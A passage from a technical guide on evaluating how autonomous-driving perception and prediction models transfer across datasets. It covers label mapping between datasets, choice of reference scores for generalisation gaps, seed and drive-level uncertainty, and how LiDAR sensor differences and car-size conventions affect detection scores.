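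Splitting a broad class is harder because the labels lack the necessary information. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of street images: Waymo with 3 classes, Cityscapes with 8, and nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, with 24. Even the most detailed list doesn't always convert to a simpler one. The nuImages class "police vehicle" includes both cars and motorcycles, which Cityscapes separates, so renaming the class isn't enough. The paper trains a model to translate labels between datasets, but this model needs labelled examples from the target dataset, so it can't be used to prepare a zero-shot model.

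Soum-Fontez and colleagues instead use five broad classes for all datasets: small vehicles (cars), medium vehicles (small trucks), large vehicles (buses), two-wheelers and pedestrians. Waymo's labels don't separate the three vehicle classes, so they split its vehicles by box volume. A large pickup could therefore end up among the small trucks.

KITTI has no medium or large vehicles in this scheme, so its mAP averages three classes while ONCE's averages five. Differences in mAP between the two datasets therefore partly reflect their class lists. For example, a detector trained on Waymo scored 28.8 mAP on ONCE over all five classes, but 37.9 over the three that KITTI also has.

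Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) estimated how much mismatched class names matter for image detectors in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They first scored only the classes that two datasets share. They then reassigned each predicted class to the target class with the closest meaning, according to a language-and-image model, without changing the boxes. This added only about 0.01 to 0.04 mAP on a scale from 0 to 1, so mismatched names explained little of the loss that remained after ordinary class matching. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of other labelling differences, such as objects that one team left out or boxes drawn to a different edge.

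### Hidden objects and box edges

KITTI's annotators graded how much of each object was hidden, but the other datasets that Wang and colleagues used lack a matching grade. They estimated one by projecting all boxes into the image and measuring how much of each box was covered by nearer boxes. Walls and hedges have no boxes, so a car behind a hedge counts as fully visible. If a detector misses that car, the miss counts as an error, although it might not have under KITTI's rules.

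The same minimum point count can also exclude different shares of objects from different datasets. The average pedestrian box contains 155 LiDAR points in KITTI and 12 in nuScenes. A rule that ignores pedestrians with fewer than ten points would probably remove few people from KITTI and many from nuScenes.

Testers often have to infer the labelling rules from the labels themselves. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) reports that, among the major LiDAR detection datasets, only nuScenes and PandaSet have published official annotation guidelines. Labels may contain errors even when guidelines are available. Ma and colleagues found many PandaSet boxes that matched no object in the camera images, and relabelled the data they used.

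Differences in where datasets draw box edges matter most for small objects. The average cyclist box measures 1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 metres in KITTI and 2.1 × 0.8 × 1.3 metres in ONCE, whose boxes leave out the rider. If a detector places a KITTI-sized box exactly where the ONCE box is, the IoU is 0.54, just above the usual cyclist threshold of 0.5. The detection then fails if the box is off by more than 23 centimetres along the bicycle's length. If the boxes were the same size, the detector could be off by up to 60 centimetres.

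Published descriptions of these conventions can conflict. *UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that nuScenes bicycle boxes exclude the rider, but the nuScenes guidelines shown by Ma and colleagues require annotators to include the rider. In their comparison, Kennerlev and colleagues also treat rider and bicycle as one object in nuImages, so the evidence favours inclusion. The average nuScenes cyclist box is only 1.3 metres tall, which seems short for a bicycle with a rider, but parked bicycles could lower the average. A tester can check by plotting the box heights of ridden and parked bicycles separately.

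### One set of detections, four scores

Suppose a detector trained with a single vehicle class is tested on a dataset with 100 labelled cars and 20 labelled trucks. It outputs 110 boxes, of which 80 match cars, 15 match trucks and 15 match nothing. The detector finds 12 of the 30 labelled vehicles beyond 50 metres, and 6 of the 15 unmatched boxes are also beyond that distance.

| Scoring rule (invented data) | Labelled objects | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
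|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars only, detected trucks are errors | 100 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 73% | 80% |
| Cars only, detected trucks ignored | 100 | 80 | 15 | 20 | 84% | 80% |
| Cars and trucks merged | 120 | 95 | 15 | 25 | 86% | 79% |
| Merged, within 50 metres | 90 | 83 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 92% |

The detector's output is identical in every row. Merging the classes removes 15 errors that came purely from the labels, and recall drops slightly because the missed trucks now count. The range limit, however, raises recall from 79% to 92% by excluding 18 vehicles that the detector actually missed.

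### What strict harmonisation leaves out

A tester who removes every difference in labelling may also remove the objects that matter most for safety. A test limited to objects within 50 metres has little bearing on motorway driving, because a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. Removing labelling differences can also exclude hidden objects. Even the Hard level that Wang and colleagues defined includes only 61% of the labelled Waymo validation cars within 70 metres. The other 39% are too hidden or too far outside the image to count at any level.

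Rare classes are especially likely to be lost, because a shared list can contain only classes that every dataset labels. The nuScenes guidelines define 18 classes and PandaSet's define 25, including strollers and wheelchairs, which Ma and colleagues say detection research tends to neglect. A five-class list has no separate class for strollers or wheelchairs.

Labelling differences can also cause problems in use. If a planner expects a cyclist's box to include the rider but the detector encloses only the bicycle, the car may leave too little room, even though the detector followed its training labels correctly.

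The strict score better measures whether a detector can perceive objects through a new sensor. Anyone who plans to use the detector also needs a score under the target dataset's own rules, with all its classes and distances. Reporting both shows how much harmonisation changed the result. For classes the detector never learned, the tester can still measure how often it placed any box on the object. This is useful because a wheelchair user whom the detector labels as a pedestrian is much better off than one it misses entirely.

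### Do tasks without object classes transfer more easily?

A task that doesn't use human-made categories might transfer better between datasets. Li and colleagues argue this for scene flow, the task of estimating how far each LiDAR point moves in three dimensions between consecutive scans. They suggest that motion follows the same physics whatever the sensor, while class definitions vary from dataset to dataset.

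UniFlow trains existing scene flow models on Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes together. It reduces nuScenes from 20 scans per second to 10 to match the other two, because a car at a given speed moves twice as far between scans at the lower rate. During training, it also shifts point clouds vertically by between −0.5 and 2 metres to imitate other sensor mounting heights, and sometimes removes every second beam from the denser datasets.

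UniFlow then tested the models on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded mainly on motorways by a truck with two 64-beam scanners. The main measure divides the error by the object's speed and averages over object types, so 0.3 means the model failed to capture 30% of the motion. The best UniFlow model scored 0.281, against 0.402 for the best model trained on TruckScenes itself. That UniFlow model uses the Flow4D architecture and is nine times larger than the original version, but size explains only a small part of the result. At the original size, Flow4D scored 0.301 with UniFlow training and 0.456 with TruckScenes training.

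Li and colleagues tested the role of categories directly by training the larger model to estimate motion and assign each point to one of four broad classes at the same time. On TruckScenes, UniFlow training gave a better motion score than training on TruckScenes itself (0.288 versus 0.462, where lower is better), but mean IoU for the classes fell from 64.6% to 40.5%. Both outputs came from the same network and the same scans, so this is good evidence that motion transferred better than classification.

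The same experiment contains a scoring error of the kind that harmonisation should prevent. On Waymo, mean IoU appears to fall from 79.1% to 64.0% with UniFlow training. The joint class list includes "other", which Waymo lacks, and the UniFlow average counts it as zero. Over the three classes that Waymo has, the average is 85.3%, an improvement. (Waymo was part of the UniFlow training data, so neither figure is zero-shot.)

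Human decisions affect motion estimation too. Each point's ground-truth motion comes from boxes that annotators drew and tracked, so a moving object that nobody boxed counts as stationary background. The main measure also groups objects by type.

The advantage also depends on speed. For objects moving more than 2 metres between scans (72 kilometres per hour), the best UniFlow model failed to capture 39% of the motion, compared with 8% for Flow4D trained on TruckScenes. UniFlow's average error, unadjusted for speed, was also worse, at 23.6 centimetres against 16.1. Li and colleagues consider that measure biased towards fast objects, but most objects a truck meets on a motorway are fast. Removing class labels from the task seems to remove one obstacle to transfer, but a model trained in cities still lacks training examples at motorway speeds.

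### Making the mapping checkable

A transfer report should include the label mapping as a file that lists every original class in both datasets, including those the tester dropped, and states whether a detection of each class counts as correct, counts as an error or is ignored. The report should also state the coordinate frame's origin and axes, the field of view, the shape and size of the range limit, and any rules about hidden objects or point counts. The same rules must apply to the transferred model and the reference model trained on the target dataset.

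Object counts before and after each filter show readers what the harmonisation removed, and scores per class let them check the averages. For example, Soum-Fontez and colleagues report an mAP of 38.2 on ONCE for their detector trained on several datasets, but their five class scores average 32.3. One of the numbers must be wrong, so the gain over the best detector trained on a single dataset, which scored 28.8, could be 9.4 points or only 3.5. Their mean of 9.9 for the KITTI-trained detector covers only the three classes that KITTI has, and would be 6.0 over all five.

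Before running any model, the tester can also check the conversion code by scoring the target dataset's own labels as if they were detections. After conversion to the source format and back, the labels should score an AP of 100 in every class that the mapping keeps separate. A lower score suggests a mistake in the coordinates, filters or class table. The check won't catch a poor choice of mapping, so the tester should also publish the detector's raw boxes so that others can rescore them under different rules.

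## Measuring the generalisation gap

Once the splits are clean and the labels match, a tester can measure the gap by running the source-trained model on the target and comparing its score with a reference. The choice of reference can greatly change the result. A LiDAR detector that Wang and colleagues trained on nuScenes scored 36.7 AP in 3D on easy Waymo cars. The gap is 1.4 points relative to the detector's score of 38.1 on easy nuScenes cars, but 48.6 points relative to the 85.3 that the same kind of detector scored on easy Waymo cars when trained on Waymo.

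### Which question each reference answers

Write s(A→B) for the score of a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, with S for the source and T for the target. The two gaps are then

source-referenced gap = s(S→S) − s(S→T)

target-referenced gap = s(T→T) − s(S→T)

The source-referenced gap shows whether a model's score at home is a good forecast of its score elsewhere. The target-referenced gap estimates how much a model of the same design would gain from being trained on the target. They are linked by

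s(S→S) − s(S→T) = [s(T→T) − s(S→T)] + [s(S→S) − s(T→T)]

In the example, this is 1.4 = 48.6 − 47.2. The last term is the difference between the two home scores and doesn't measure transfer. nuScenes is a much harder dataset for this detector, probably because its 32-beam scans are sparse, and the move to Waymo's denser scans offset almost all of the loss. When Wang and colleagues scored the boxes from above, ignoring height, the nuScenes-trained detector did better on Waymo (78.8) than on nuScenes (73.4), but still worse than the Waymo-trained detector did on Waymo (90.1).

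A developer needs the raw score of 36.7 to judge whether the detector is good enough to use, because neither gap measures that. A report should therefore always print the raw scores next to any gap.

The target-trained reference can bias the gap in either direction. It has learned the target's labelling conventions and perhaps its streets, which widens the gap, but it may also have had too little training data, which narrows it. Feng and colleagues tested MTR, a trajectory predictor, on nuScenes, using the brier-minFDE error. MTR scored 3.10 when trained on Waymo and 2.86 when trained on nuScenes, a gap of 0.24. But the nuScenes training set has only 32,000 trajectories. Training on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together reduced the error to 2.27, and the gap between the Waymo-trained model and this one is 0.83.

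### Differences and ratios

The table lists the common measures in target-referenced form, where e is an error (lower is better) and m is the target score of a method meant to improve transfer.

| Measure | Formula | nuScenes to Waymo | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | s(T→T) − s(S→T) | 48.6 points | Whether the reference was strong or weak |
| Relative difference | [s(T→T) − s(S→T)] / s(T→T) | 57% | How high either score was |
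| Error ratio | e(S→T) / e(T→T) | 4.3, with 100 − AP as the error | How large the errors were, and how uncertain a small denominator is |
| Share of the gap closed | [m − s(S→T)] / [s(T→T) − s(S→T)] | Needs a transfer method | How large the gap was and how much of it remains |

Many papers use the source score s(S→S) in place of s(T→T). Names also vary, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. For example, *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017) mentions a "transfer ratio" and an "in-domain ratio".

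Ratios of scores and ratios of errors can make the same result look very different. A fall from 98 to 96 AP is a 2% loss of score, but it doubles the distance from a perfect score. Error ratios also become unstable when the reference error is close to zero. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and 0.51% in Holland Village, a district of Singapore. The ratio is 51, but the reported rates are rounded to two decimals, so the true ratio could be from about 34 to 103.

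A model's ratio to its source score can also be high because the source score is low. On easy Waymo cars, the nuScenes-trained detector kept 96% of its source score of 38.1, while a Lyft-trained detector kept only 74% of its own. Anyone choosing by this ratio would pick the nuScenes-trained detector, although the Lyft-trained one scored 64.7 on Waymo, 28 points more.

*AD-SAM* (2025) uses such a ratio, called retention, as evidence of robustness. It reports that its image segmenter, trained on Cityscapes, retained 84.9% of its score there when tested on BDD100K, another set of street images, while three rivals retained 82.0%, 81.3% and 71.4%. The paper presents retention as a way to account for differences in home performance, but a lower home score raises the ratio for any given score on BDD100K, so the percentages alone don't show which segmenter was best on BDD100K.

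Even strong models can rank differently by relative drop than by score on unseen data. *Fail2Drive* (2026) compares planners in a simulator on familiar routes and on altered versions. HiP-AD had the smallest relative drop of the four strongest planners (15.1%), but TransFuser++ scored highest on the altered routes, with a drop of 16.5%.

A small loss also looks larger in relative terms when a detector scores low on its own camera rig. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, divide each loss by that score, which averaged 0.163 mAP for the best detector and 0.090 for the weakest. A loss of 0.03 mAP would therefore count as 18% for the best detector and 33% for the weakest.

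### The share of the gap closed

Papers that propose a transfer method often report how much of the gap it closes. Kuang and colleagues trained a BEVDepth detector on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo. It scored 0.040 mAP by direct transfer and 0.381 with their method, while a BEVDepth detector trained on Waymo scored 0.552. The method therefore closed (0.381 − 0.040) / (0.552 − 0.040), or 67% of the gap. On their main measure, NDS*, it closed 71%. Half of NDS* is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the positions, sizes and headings of the objects it finds.

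The share can exceed 100% or fall below zero. *ST3D* (2021) adapts LiDAR detectors by training them on their own confident detections in unlabelled target data, so it is domain adaptation, not zero-shot. Combined with Wang and colleagues' correction for car size, it raised a Waymo-trained detector's bird's-eye-view AP on KITTI from 67.6 to 85.8. The KITTI-trained reference scored 83.3, so the share was 116%. For a nuScenes-trained detector on KITTI, the size correction alone had a share of −38% in bird's-eye view but +6% in 3D, so reporting only one percentage would leave out either the harm or the benefit.

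The share of the gap that a method closes is more sensitive to noise when the gap is small. The gap from Waymo to Lyft was 11.6 AP points in bird's-eye view, so a one-point change in the method's AP moves the share by almost 9 percentage points. The gap from nuScenes to KITTI was 55.5 points in 3D, so the same change moves the share by less than 2 percentage points.

The share is worth recomputing from the raw scores. For Waymo to Lyft, the *ST3D* results table lists shares of 15.71% and 17.81% for the version with size correction, the same figures it lists for Waymo to nuScenes. The raw Lyft scores give 29.7% and 25.3%, so *ST3D* probably copied the shares from the wrong row.

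Some papers report a similar percentage with a different reference. In the Boston experiment, adapting the planner while it drove reduced its path error in One-North, another district of Singapore, from 1.06 to 0.90 metres. The paper reports this as a 35.6% recovery, using the planner's error of 0.61 metres in Boston as the target. This percentage does not show how well a planner trained in One-North would do there. The adaptation would have closed 62% of the gap if that planner's error were 0.80 metres, but 29% if it were 0.50 metres.

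### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows results for every combination of training and test dataset. This one gives the errors Feng and colleagues reported for MTR, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo Open Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

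Scores within a column are directly comparable because they come from the same test data. In the Argoverse 2 column, training on Waymo works better than training on nuScenes (3.63 against 4.50), but both fall well short of training on Argoverse 2 itself (2.08).

Each row gives one trained model's scores on several targets. These scores depend on both how well the model transfers and how hard each target is. The Waymo-trained model's error rises by 0.97 from Waymo to nuScenes. Of this, 0.73 is the difference between the two home scores, and only 0.24 is the target-referenced gap.

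A detector can score higher on the target to which it transfers less well. Wang and colleagues' Lyft-trained detector scored 39.4 AP on easy KITTI cars and 23.9 on easy nuScenes cars, but it was 43.1 points below the KITTI-trained detector on KITTI and only 14.2 below the nuScenes-trained detector on nuScenes. To compare targets along a row, a tester should first subtract each score from the target-trained score in the same column.

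Bader and colleagues avoid most of this problem by rendering the same simulated scenes through every camera rig. The targets then contain the same traffic, although some rigs capture more of it than others. When they trained a detector on six rigs together, it no longer had a single training-rig score to use as a baseline, so they compared it with detectors trained on each test rig instead.

Transfer also depends on direction, so no single number can describe how far apart two datasets are for a model. MTR's target-referenced gap is 5.25 from nuScenes to Waymo and 0.24 from Waymo to nuScenes. Chakraborty and colleagues found strong asymmetry among image detectors too.

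Row averages that include the home score favour a source whose own test set is easy. If the home score is left out, each row averages over a different set of targets. Averaging the target-referenced gaps reduces both problems.

### Controls for data size and difficulty

The scores in a column reflect every difference between the training sets, including size. MTR had 1.8 million training trajectories from Waymo and 32,000 from nuScenes, so Waymo's advantage as a source might have come from quantity alone. Feng and colleagues checked this by training another predictor on 30,000 samples from each dataset, and Waymo remained the best source. Wang and colleagues cut Waymo from 122,000 training images to 12,000, close to the size of most of their other datasets. But KITTI had only 3,712, which may partly explain why their KITTI-trained detectors transferred poorly.

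A trivial baseline helps measure how difficult the target dataset is. For trajectories, the usual choice is constant velocity, which assumes that every road user keeps its current speed and direction. It isn't trained, so any difference in its error between two datasets comes from the data, including how the scenes were selected, as with NAVSIM's filtering. Suppose constant velocity has an error of 8 metres on one target and 4 on another, and a model has errors of 4 and 3. The model's error is lower on the second target, but it is only a quarter below the baseline's there, compared with half on the first.

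Feng and colleagues use a similar idea to grade single trajectories. They extrapolate each one with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and take the final error as its difficulty. About 42% of nuScenes and 46% of Argoverse 2 trajectories have a difficulty below 10, compared with 24% in Waymo. Some of the large errors in the Waymo column are therefore due to harder trajectories.

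### Training the model more than once

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds can score alike on familiar data but differently on new data, because the training data do not determine how the model should behave on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows this mathematically in a simple model where any two random initialisations have the same error on familiar data.

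The effect of the seed varies in practice. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world data shifts, the standard deviation across seeds averaged 2.6 percentage points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The difference is modest, perhaps because the benchmark provides several training domains and a shifted validation set for choosing models.

Results can vary widely between training runs even when a model is tested on the dataset it was trained on. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, retrained the later modules of the planner UniAD with five seeds, and its average collision rate on nuScenes ranged from 0.21% to 0.30%. A paper that compared an old method's worst run with a new method's best run could therefore report a 30% reduction in collisions from the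 seed alone.

The uncertainty in a gap comes from both of the scores being compared. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the transferred model and 2.0 for the reference, the gap between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(2.6² + 2.0²), or 3.3 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 1.5. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a simulation study on medical imaging, finds that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

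Kuang and colleagues report their main results as single values. Their Waymo-trained detector beats the best earlier method on nuScenes by 0.004 NDS*, which could easily be chance. When the detector is trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, its lead is 0.054, which is much less likely to be chance.

### Counting drives instead of frames

The choice of test recordings also adds uncertainty. The 6,019 labelled frames in the nuScenes validation set come from only 150 drives of about 20 seconds each. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same cars and positions, so a detector that misses a parked van in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

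Suppose a detector finds the nearest car in 80% of 6,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 80% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,000), which is 1.0 percentage point. Now suppose the frames come from 150 drives of 40 frames each, and assume that results within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.3 = 12.7

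The 6,000 frames then carry as much information as 472 independent ones, and the interval widens from 79.0–81.0% to 76.4–83.6%. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

| Assumed correlation within a drive | Equivalent independent frames | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 80% ± 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,224 | 80% ± 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 472 | 80% ± 3.6 |
| 1 | 150 | 80% ± 6.4 |

Labelling four times as many frames from the same drives would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, it would raise the equivalent number of independent frames from 472 to 493, while doubling the number of drives would raise it to 944.

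Testers don't need to know the correlation, because they can use a bootstrap. Xiong and colleagues draw 150 drives at random, allowing repeats, keep all the frames of each drive and recompute the score. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Resampling should use the largest groups of frames that are likely to share errors. For NAVSIM, *Language2Drive* (2026) resamples the 19 original recordings instead of the scenes cut from them. Xiong and colleagues' simulator test has 28,025 samples from only 14 scenes, so they resample the scenes. With so few units, the resulting interval is only a rough estimate.

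To compare two models, a tester should score both on the same resampled drives and compute an interval for the difference in their scores. Xiong and colleagues did this for two monitors that predict whether a planner's path will end in a collision. On the planner VAD, the monitors' AP intervals overlapped, at 30.3–49.3 and 40.9–59.8. But the difference on the same drives was 10.7 points, with an interval of 4.5–17.0, so the better monitor's lead was clear. Some drives are harder for both monitors, and comparing them on the same drives cancels much of that shared variation.

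This pairing is possible for target-referenced gaps, because both models run on the same target drives, but not for source-referenced gaps, whose two scores come from different test sets.

Paired intervals often show that a ranking is less certain than it looks. *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, resamples 5,911 scenes to compare 23 models. The interval for the difference includes zero for every pair of adjacent models ranked second to seventh. If some of these scenes come from the same drive, the true intervals are wider still. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two training stages in the same way and finds no consistent overall improvement.

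Resampling drives does not measure variation between training seeds, because the trained model stays the same. A full test needs several training runs as well as confidence intervals computed by resampling drives.

### Scores by distance, manoeuvre and difficulty

Average error depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a hypothetical predictor A has an error of 1.0 metre on straight driving and 6.0 metres on turns, while predictor B has errors of 1.3 and 4.0 metres. On a source dataset with 10% turns, A is slightly better, averaging 1.50 metres against 1.57 for B. If their errors on straight driving and turns stay the same on a target dataset with 30% turns, the ranking reverses, with B averaging 2.11 metres and A 2.50.

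Real datasets differ in their mix of manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues found that the share of turns in Waymo is about twice that in Argoverse 2 or nuScenes. A tester can report results for each manoeuvre separately and recompute the target dataset's average using the source dataset's mix of manoeuvres. If most of the gap then disappears, it arose mainly because the target dataset has more of the manoeuvres that the model already predicted poorly.

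Feng and colleagues' results by manoeuvre and difficulty show that an average can hide cases where more data helps little or not at all. On nuScenes, training MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone cut the average error from 2.86 to 2.27. On left turns it fell from 4.85 to 2.82, but for stationary cars it rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23, although the paper's text describes an improvement for every type. The error fell from 4.52 to 2.97 on medium-difficulty cases, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on hard ones.

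For detectors, distance to the object matters most. On Argoverse, Wang and colleagues' Lyft-trained detector scored 81.0 in bird's-eye view within 30 metres, and their Waymo-trained detector scored 80.6. Between 50 and 70 metres, the Waymo-trained detector led 26.9 to 23.1. The short-range difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the long-range one could matter to a developer whose vehicles need early warning on fast roads.

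Smaller groups also contain fewer objects, so each should be reported with its own interval and its number of objects and drives. At long range, the scoring rule can also distort results. On nuScenes cars between 30 and 50 metres away, the detectors trained on Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo all scored exactly 9.1 AP in 3D, while the nuScenes-trained reference scored 4.1. The three higher-scoring detectors were probably not better, because an older KITTI rule averages precision at 11 levels of recall, starting at zero. Under that rule, a detector scores 100 / 11, or 9.1, if its most confident detection is correct but it finds less than a tenth of the cars.

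## LiDAR models on an unseen sensor

The size of a generalisation gap doesn't show what caused it. When a LiDAR model fails on a new dataset, one possible cause is the new scanner, which can return different points from the same car. The best-known study of the problem, however, traced most of the loss to differences in the size of the cars. Later experiments suggest that both matter, and that their relative importance depends on the datasets, the distance and the type of object.

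### How a scanner changes the points on a car

The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 30 metres ahead, fills about 3.4 degrees of the scanner's horizontal view and 2.9 degrees of its vertical view. The table shows the estimated number of points it receives, based on the scanner data that Soum-Fontez and colleagues list. This assumes that the beams are evenly spaced and every pulse returns.

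| Dataset | Beams | Vertical range | Points per beam in one turn | Beams on the car | Points on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32 | −30.0° to 10.0° | 1,084 | 2.2 | 23 |
| KITTI | 64 | −23.6° to 3.2° | 1,863 | 6.7 | 120 |
| Waymo | 64 | −17.6° to 2.4° | 2,258 | 9.0 | 194 |

The KITTI and Waymo scanners have the same number of beams, but Waymo's cover a narrower range of angles, so more of them land on the car. The nuScenes scanner turns twice as fast as KITTI's, so it fires fewer pulses per turn. At 60 metres, each scanner's point count on the car falls to about a quarter, which is six points for nuScenes.

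*MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark of roadside scanners with 16 to 128 beams, supports the view that beam angles matter more than beam count. An 80-beam scanner gave results broadly comparable to those of a 128-beam one because the two have nearly identical layouts of downward beams. The number of beams that reached an object was more informative than the scanner's total. For cars within 20 metres, this number ranged from 4.5 to 67.5, and a regression associated that range with a difference in average IoU of 11.2 percentage points for one detector and 17.6 for another. The regression used only 47 group averages, so the exact figures are uncertain.

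Mounting height changes which surfaces the beams reach. From 1.9 metres up, a scanner's beams can reach the roof of a 1.5-metre-tall car, and a beam tilted 2 degrees downwards meets the road 54 metres away. From 1 metre up, the beams cannot reach the roof, and the same beam meets the road 29 metres away. Changing the height therefore changes the spacing of the rings that the beams draw on the road, even if the scanner is the same.

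Neural networks can learn to depend on these patterns in different ways. A voxel-based network divides space into small cells and computes features from the points in each. Suppose the cells are 0.2 metres tall. On a car 30 metres away, KITTI's beams are about 0.22 metres apart and fill nearly every cell, whereas those of nuScenes are 0.68 metres apart and leave most cells empty. KITTI's training data contains few nearby cars with such gaps. A point-based network summarises the neighbours around selected points, so it learns what a bumper or a door looks like at the density of its training data. Many such networks first remove or repeat points to reach a fixed number, which equalises the number of points but not their arrangement.

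### Cars found but badly boxed

Wang and colleagues trained two detectors, the point-based PointRCNN and the voxel-based PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested them on all five: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and the first version of Argoverse, which was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh. The main results are for PointRCNN at an IoU threshold of 0.7 on easy cars, which are unobstructed and within 30 metres.

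In bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the KITTI-trained detector scored 45.2 AP on Waymo, compared with 90.1 for the Waymo-trained one. The gap was larger in 3D, at 11.9 against 85.3. To find out whether detectors were missing cars on an unseen dataset or boxing them badly, the researchers lowered the IoU threshold, using KITTI as the target. AP rose immediately and levelled off below a threshold of 0.4. At that point, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that they had found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes around them.

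Next, the researchers gave each detected box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 the car's true size from the labels, without changing the box's heading or the centre of its base. The KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This also rules out a simple error in sensor height, because resizing would have left any boxes floating above the road where they were.

The geometry explains why size matters so much. According to the paper's supplement, the average car measures 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. If two boxes of these sizes share a centre and heading, the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger, so their IoU is the ratio of their volumes:

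IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.64 / 18.13 = 0.53

The KITTI box has 81% of the Waymo box's length, 77% of its width and 85% of its height. Any one of these differences alone would leave the IoU above 0.7, but multiplying the three ratios gives an IoU of 0.53. The rounded averages from Soum-Fontez and colleagues gave 0.57. If a box is too small by the same proportion in all three dimensions, the IoU falls below 0.7 once that proportion exceeds about 11%.

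Correcting the size of a predicted box doesn't always fix the detection, because the scanner sees only the near sides of a car, and a box aligned with those sides can have its centre in the wrong place. If the detector places a KITTI-sized box flush with the nearest corner of a Waymo car, the box's centre is off by 0.46 metres along the car's length and 0.25 metres across its width. Correcting the box's size without moving its centre gives an IoU of 0.67, which is still too low for the detection to count.

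### Resizing the training cars

The researchers then tried corrections that a developer could make without labelling a new dataset. Their main method, statistical normalisation, changes the source data instead of the detector's output. To prepare a KITTI-trained detector for Waymo, they made every labelled KITTI car 0.91 metres longer, 0.49 metres wider and 0.26 metres taller, matching the differences between the average car sizes in the two datasets. They stretched the LiDAR points inside each box to match, put them back into the scene and continued training the detector on the altered scenes.

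The table compares this method with the alternatives for a KITTI-trained PointRCNN, in 3D AP on easy cars.

| Correction | Information about the target | Waymo | Lyft | Argoverse | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct transfer) | None | 11.9 | 51.8 | 27.7 | 13.3 |
| Size difference added to the predicted boxes | Mean car size | 16.2 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Training cars resized using sales figures | Country | 22.8 | 69.9 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
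| Training cars resized to the target mean | Mean car size | 53.3 | 73.3 | 48.2 | 23.9 |
| Further training on target scenes | Ten labelled scenes | 70.9 | 78.1 | 49.2 | 21.7 |
| True size given to each detected car | Labels of the test cars | 77.1 | 74.8 | 65.7 | 33.5 |
| Target-trained reference | Full training set | 85.3 | 87.3 | 57.8 | 38.1 |

Only the first row is zero-shot. The row with sales figures uses no target recordings, but the developer has to know which country the target data comes from. The row with true sizes is useful only for diagnosis, since it requires ground-truth sizes from the test set.

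Adding the size difference directly to the predicted boxes often made them worse. Wang and colleagues found that the predictions had already shifted somewhat towards the target sizes, so adding the full difference overcorrected them. On Waymo, the corrected boxes had an AP of 86.1 when viewed from above but only 16.2 in 3D, so the remaining error must have been vertical.

The sales figures worked nearly as well as the dataset averages on Lyft but far worse on Waymo. The average car sold in the US was 5.15 metres long and 1.93 metres wide, while Waymo's average box is shorter but wider (2.11 metres). The mix of vehicles could explain some of this, but Waymo's annotators may also draw wider boxes, for example by including the mirrors. The apparent difference between German and American cars may therefore be partly due to labelling.

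Ten labelled scenes closed 80% of the gap on Waymo, compared with 56% for resizing. In the other direction, detectors first trained on Lyft or Waymo needed only 20 labelled KITTI scenes to match a detector trained from scratch on 500. These results are a strong argument for labelling target data, even if a developer can label only a few scenes.

### How far car size explains the loss

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size explains most of the gap. Their full results support this for transfers to or from KITTI, but less so for the others. Each cell in the next table gives the AP from direct transfer, then the AP with true sizes, again for PointRCNN on easy cars.

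| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 / 84.6 | 27.7 / 65.7 | 13.3 / 33.5 | 51.8 / 74.8 | 11.9 / 77.1 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 / 59.2 | 57.8 / 77.3 | 21.8 / 26.7 | 67.4 / 75.6 | 40.2 / 74.7 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 / 63.9 | 21.8 / 52.5 | 38.1 / 46.4 | 38.2 / 65.2 | 36.7 / 62.9 |
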